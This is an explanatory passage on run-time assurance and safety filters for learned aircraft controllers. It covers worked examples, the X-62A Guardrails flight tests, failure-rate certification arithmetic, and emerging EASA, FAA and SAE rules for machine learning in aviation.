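Engineers call the arrangement on the X-62A run-time assurance. A monitor checks an unverified controller and switches control to a trusted backup while recovery is still possible. Ordinary F-16s have a similar system for human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if that path leads to a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the system with saving several lives.

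The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the one-dimensional plant from the first section, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2, must satisfy |x| ≤ 4. The clipped policy u = −1.2x can serve as the backup because it keeps the state in this set.

Suppose the monitor switches to the backup only when x exceeds 4. At x = 3.9, a faulty network outputs u = 0, and a push of 0.2 takes the state to 4.88. The backup then applies its strongest input, u = −1, but with the same push the next state is 5.06. The state continues to grow because the backup took over one step too late.

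The monitor must therefore look ahead. It should let the network's input through only if

f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W,

where S is a robust invariant set of the backup, here |x| ≤ 4. If the input fails this test, the monitor applies the backup's input, which passes by the definition of S. Each step then ends in S, so the same choice is available at the next step. As with the backup plans of Clement and colleagues, nothing in this argument depends on the network.

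### The safety filter

Switching fully to the backup can be more disruptive than necessary. A safety filter instead applies the acceptable input closest to the network's choice:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖ subject to f(x, u, w) in S for every w in W.

For the one-dimensional plant and positive x, the worst push is w = 0.2, so the constraint is 1.2x + u + 0.2 ≤ 4, or

u ≤ 3.8 − 1.2x.

At x = 2 this allows every input up to the limit of 1, so the filter never changes the network's output. At x = 3.9 it requires u ≤ −0.88. The filter leaves a network output of −0.95 unchanged but replaces −0.5 with −0.88, whereas switching to the backup would have applied −1. At x = 4 the only acceptable input is −1, the strongest the actuator can deliver.

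The filter guarantees constraint satisfaction but not stability. If the network always outputs u = 1, the filtered plant soon enters the range between 3.6 and 4 and remains there, so it stays within its limit but never approaches its target. Donti and colleagues avoided this problem by projecting the network's output onto inputs that make a Lyapunov function decrease.

The guarantee also now depends on the filter's model and disturbance bound rather than on the network. If disturbances can reach 0.3, keeping the state within the limit from x = 4 requires an input of −1.1, which is not available. A filter designed for disturbances of up to 0.2 would still let the state get this close to the limit. At x = 3.9, it would allow u = −0.88, and a disturbance of 0.3 would then take the state to 4.1.

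The formula from the first section gives |x| ≤ 3.5 as the largest set that the plant can hold against disturbances of 0.3. The engineer would have to base the filter on this smaller set.

Measurement and model errors have the same effect. If the sensor reads 3.9 when the true state is 3.95, the filter accepts −0.88, and the state can reach 4.06. If the plant's growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the state can go from 4 to 4.2 under full input. The engineer has to include all these errors in W or leave a margin for them.

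In return, the proof does not change when someone retrains the network. This matters for a team that loads a new policy into an aircraft within hours, because no verifier in the previous sections could check a network for a plant of this size in that time.

### A filter flown on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. The untrusted controller in these tests was a human pilot told to break the limits.

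Their aircraft model has eight states, too many for computing an invariant set on a grid. They define the set indirectly, through a backup manoeuvre: a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. At each moment, the filter simulates this turn from the current state. Let h be the margin to the nearest limit, negative if the aircraft has crossed it, and let h_b be at least zero if the turn ends in a state from which the backup remains safe. The filter computes

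h_I = the smaller of (lowest h during the turn) and (h_b at its end).

If h_I ≥ 0, the aircraft can still escape by turning. The states with h_I ≥ 0 form an invariant set under the backup, because an aircraft partway through a safe turn can safely finish it.

Guardrails does not search for the closest acceptable input, which would require the gradient of h_I and a lot of computation. It blends the two commands:

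u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h_I)).

The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the boundary of the safe set, λ is 1 and only the backup acts.

The proof assumes continuous time, in which an aircraft cannot leave the set without crossing its boundary. A controller that acts in discrete steps could jump over the boundary. In the one-dimensional plant at x = 3.9, with a margin of 0.1 and β = 5, λ is 0.61. Blending an input of 0 with the backup's −1 then gives −0.61, which is weaker than the −0.88 that the filter requires. The short time steps of a flight computer reduce this error, but the theorem does not cover it.

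The team completed 14 test points in five flights.

| Limit | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | To fly through the ceiling and then the floor | The aircraft stayed inside, with some oscillation near the limits |
| Boundary of a permitted area | To fly at the boundary and then roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
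| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | To pull much harder than 4 g | The aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |

Singletary and colleagues report success on all test points, although the load factor exceeded its limit. Guardrails simplifies this part of the filter by clamping the command to the permitted range instead of keeping the measured load factor in an invariant set. Clamping would be enough in their model, where the aircraft's response approaches the command gradually and never overshoots. The real response is more complicated and did overshoot. A margin on the command would fix this, just as tightened limits protect the reactor designs against input errors.

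The model also leaves out wind, so the guarantee holds only for nominal, wind-free conditions. An aircraft flying towards a boundary at 200 metres per second, and starting its turn with a bank of 60 degrees, needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to the boundary. In that time, a tailwind of 15 metres per second would carry it about 280 metres further than the model predicts. In the tests, Guardrails began to intervene well before the altitude floor, which provides some protection, but no one has calculated how much wind this margin can offset.

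If the test points were random draws, fourteen successes would support a failure probability of at most 28% at 99% confidence. A pilot who attacks the limits is a more severe test than random flying, so the flights are stronger evidence than this bound alone. They do not show how the filter works with a learned policy, which may issue abrupt commands that a human would not. The 2024 simulation study combined a network with run-time assurance on a model of the X-62A, in an encounter with another aircraft. The enhanced safety rules that the school tested in April 2026 appear to have a similar purpose, but Kohler gives no results.

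### When the monitor and the backup are also learned

Xiong and colleagues used networks for the protection as well. They first trained a policy to keep a simulated F-16 level and within its flight limits. Random changes to the starting state within the simulation's allowed range led to violations in 0.01% of cases, while a directed search within the same range found violations in 2.60%.

They then trained a classifier to recognise dangerous states and a second policy to recover from them. The combination succeeded in 96.4% of cases. It is useful when the policy's internals and the plant's equations are unknown, but 96.4% is a measured rate, not a guarantee. The classifier can miss a dangerous state, and the recovery policy has no invariant set. Run-time assurance requires a backup that engineers can trust for reasons other than a high score in similar tests.

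### Failures rarer than one in a billion hours

Civil rules are much stricter than those for the X-62A, a military research aircraft with a pilot on board. For large aeroplanes, rule 25.1309 in both the American and European certification codes requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. A catastrophic failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Official guidance on the rule interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour.

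The figure comes from accident records. Large aeroplanes once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Guidance for small aeroplanes is more lenient and has allowed 10⁻⁶ for the simplest ones.

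The first section's calculation for successful test runs also gives the flying time needed to show such a rate. Let r = 10⁻⁹ be the failure rate per hour, and assume that it is constant and that failures are independent. At 99% confidence, the number of hours T without a failure must satisfy

(1 − r)^T ≈ e^(−rT) ≤ 0.01, so T ≥ ln(100)/r = 4.605/10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours.

One aircraft would have to fly for 525,000 years, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ hours, without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 525 years. Accepting 95% confidence reduces the total only to 3.0 × 10⁹ hours, and a single failure during the test raises it to 6.6 × 10⁹ hours at the original confidence. The looser bound from Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ hours.

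The hours must also represent the conditions in use, and the policy must not change. Every retraining restarts the count of hours unless the engineers can prove that the change is harmless.

A thousand processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate 4.6 billion flight hours in about 192 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft, a limit that also applied to differentiable predictive control. Shield AI, DARPA and the test pilots all found differences between simulation and flight within a few dozen flights, so no one could assume that the simulator is accurate to one event in a billion hours.

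### Current and proposed rules for machine learning

Under the standard DO-178C, developers of conventional aircraft software show that they followed a strict process, in which each line of code traces back to a requirement and tests cover the whole program. Regulators do not ask them to estimate the code's failure probability through testing. The more severe the consequences of a failure, the more evidence developers need, from level D up to level A for catastrophic failures. A supplement, DO-333, lets a formal proof replace some of the tests. Neural networks do not fit this scheme, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

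The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to write rules for learned policies in aircraft. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its consultation page. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist a human (Level 1) and systems that work together with one (Level 2). A policy that flies an aircraft on its own would probably fall outside both levels. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation.

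In a paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, EASA describes the evidence it expects. The developer declares an operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and shows that the system performs its function safely and reliably there. The evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, checks on the training data, and performance monitoring, and it must connect to the aircraft's safety assessment. This list allows statistical tests and formal proofs, but it does not specify how many test runs would be enough or require a proof.

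The declared domain resembles the sets X and W of a deterministic guarantee, since both specify where a claim holds. But a domain can be described in words, such as a type of airspace and weather, while a verifier needs exact bounds. Someone has to translate the description into bounds, and if the translation left out a wind, the proof would omit it too, as the model in Guardrails did.

The industry standard has a more advanced text but no wider scope. SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025 and describes it as a process standard, so, like DO-178C, it mainly concerns how developers work and what they document.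 SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting, gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

The standard needs additional work to cover reinforcement learning, which produced the dogfighting policies. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate document on these gaps, with a target date of June 2027. Rules for supervised learning can require a representative set of labelled examples, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data as it explores, and the data change with the policy.

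The FAA has issued principles for machine learning rather than a detailed proposal like EASA's. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service, and it recommends starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. Rule 25.1309 applies in the meantime, whatever technology a system uses.

The development standard ARP4754 already allows for architectural protection. If a catastrophe requires two independent functions to fail together, one can meet level A and the other a lower level, though not below C. A conventional filter could therefore meet level A while the learned policy meets level C. The policy would still need evidence for level C, and the new standard is meant to settle how to provide it for a neural network.

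Suppose the policy gives a dangerous command no more than once in 100 hours. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 460 hours without such a command. To keep the combined rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the filter must fail to correct no more than one dangerous command in ten million. Showing that by testing, at the same confidence, would take about 46 million dangerous commands, all of them corrected, so the engineer would have to rely on a proof of the filter's logic and a conventional reliability analysis of its hardware.

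Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the filter's failures are independent of the policy's. A fault in a shared airspeed sensor could cause both to fail at once. If one in 1,000 dangerous commands came from a sensor fault that also disabled the filter, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the limit. The filter would need its own sensors, or a way to detect the fault, before its proof could provide much assurance.
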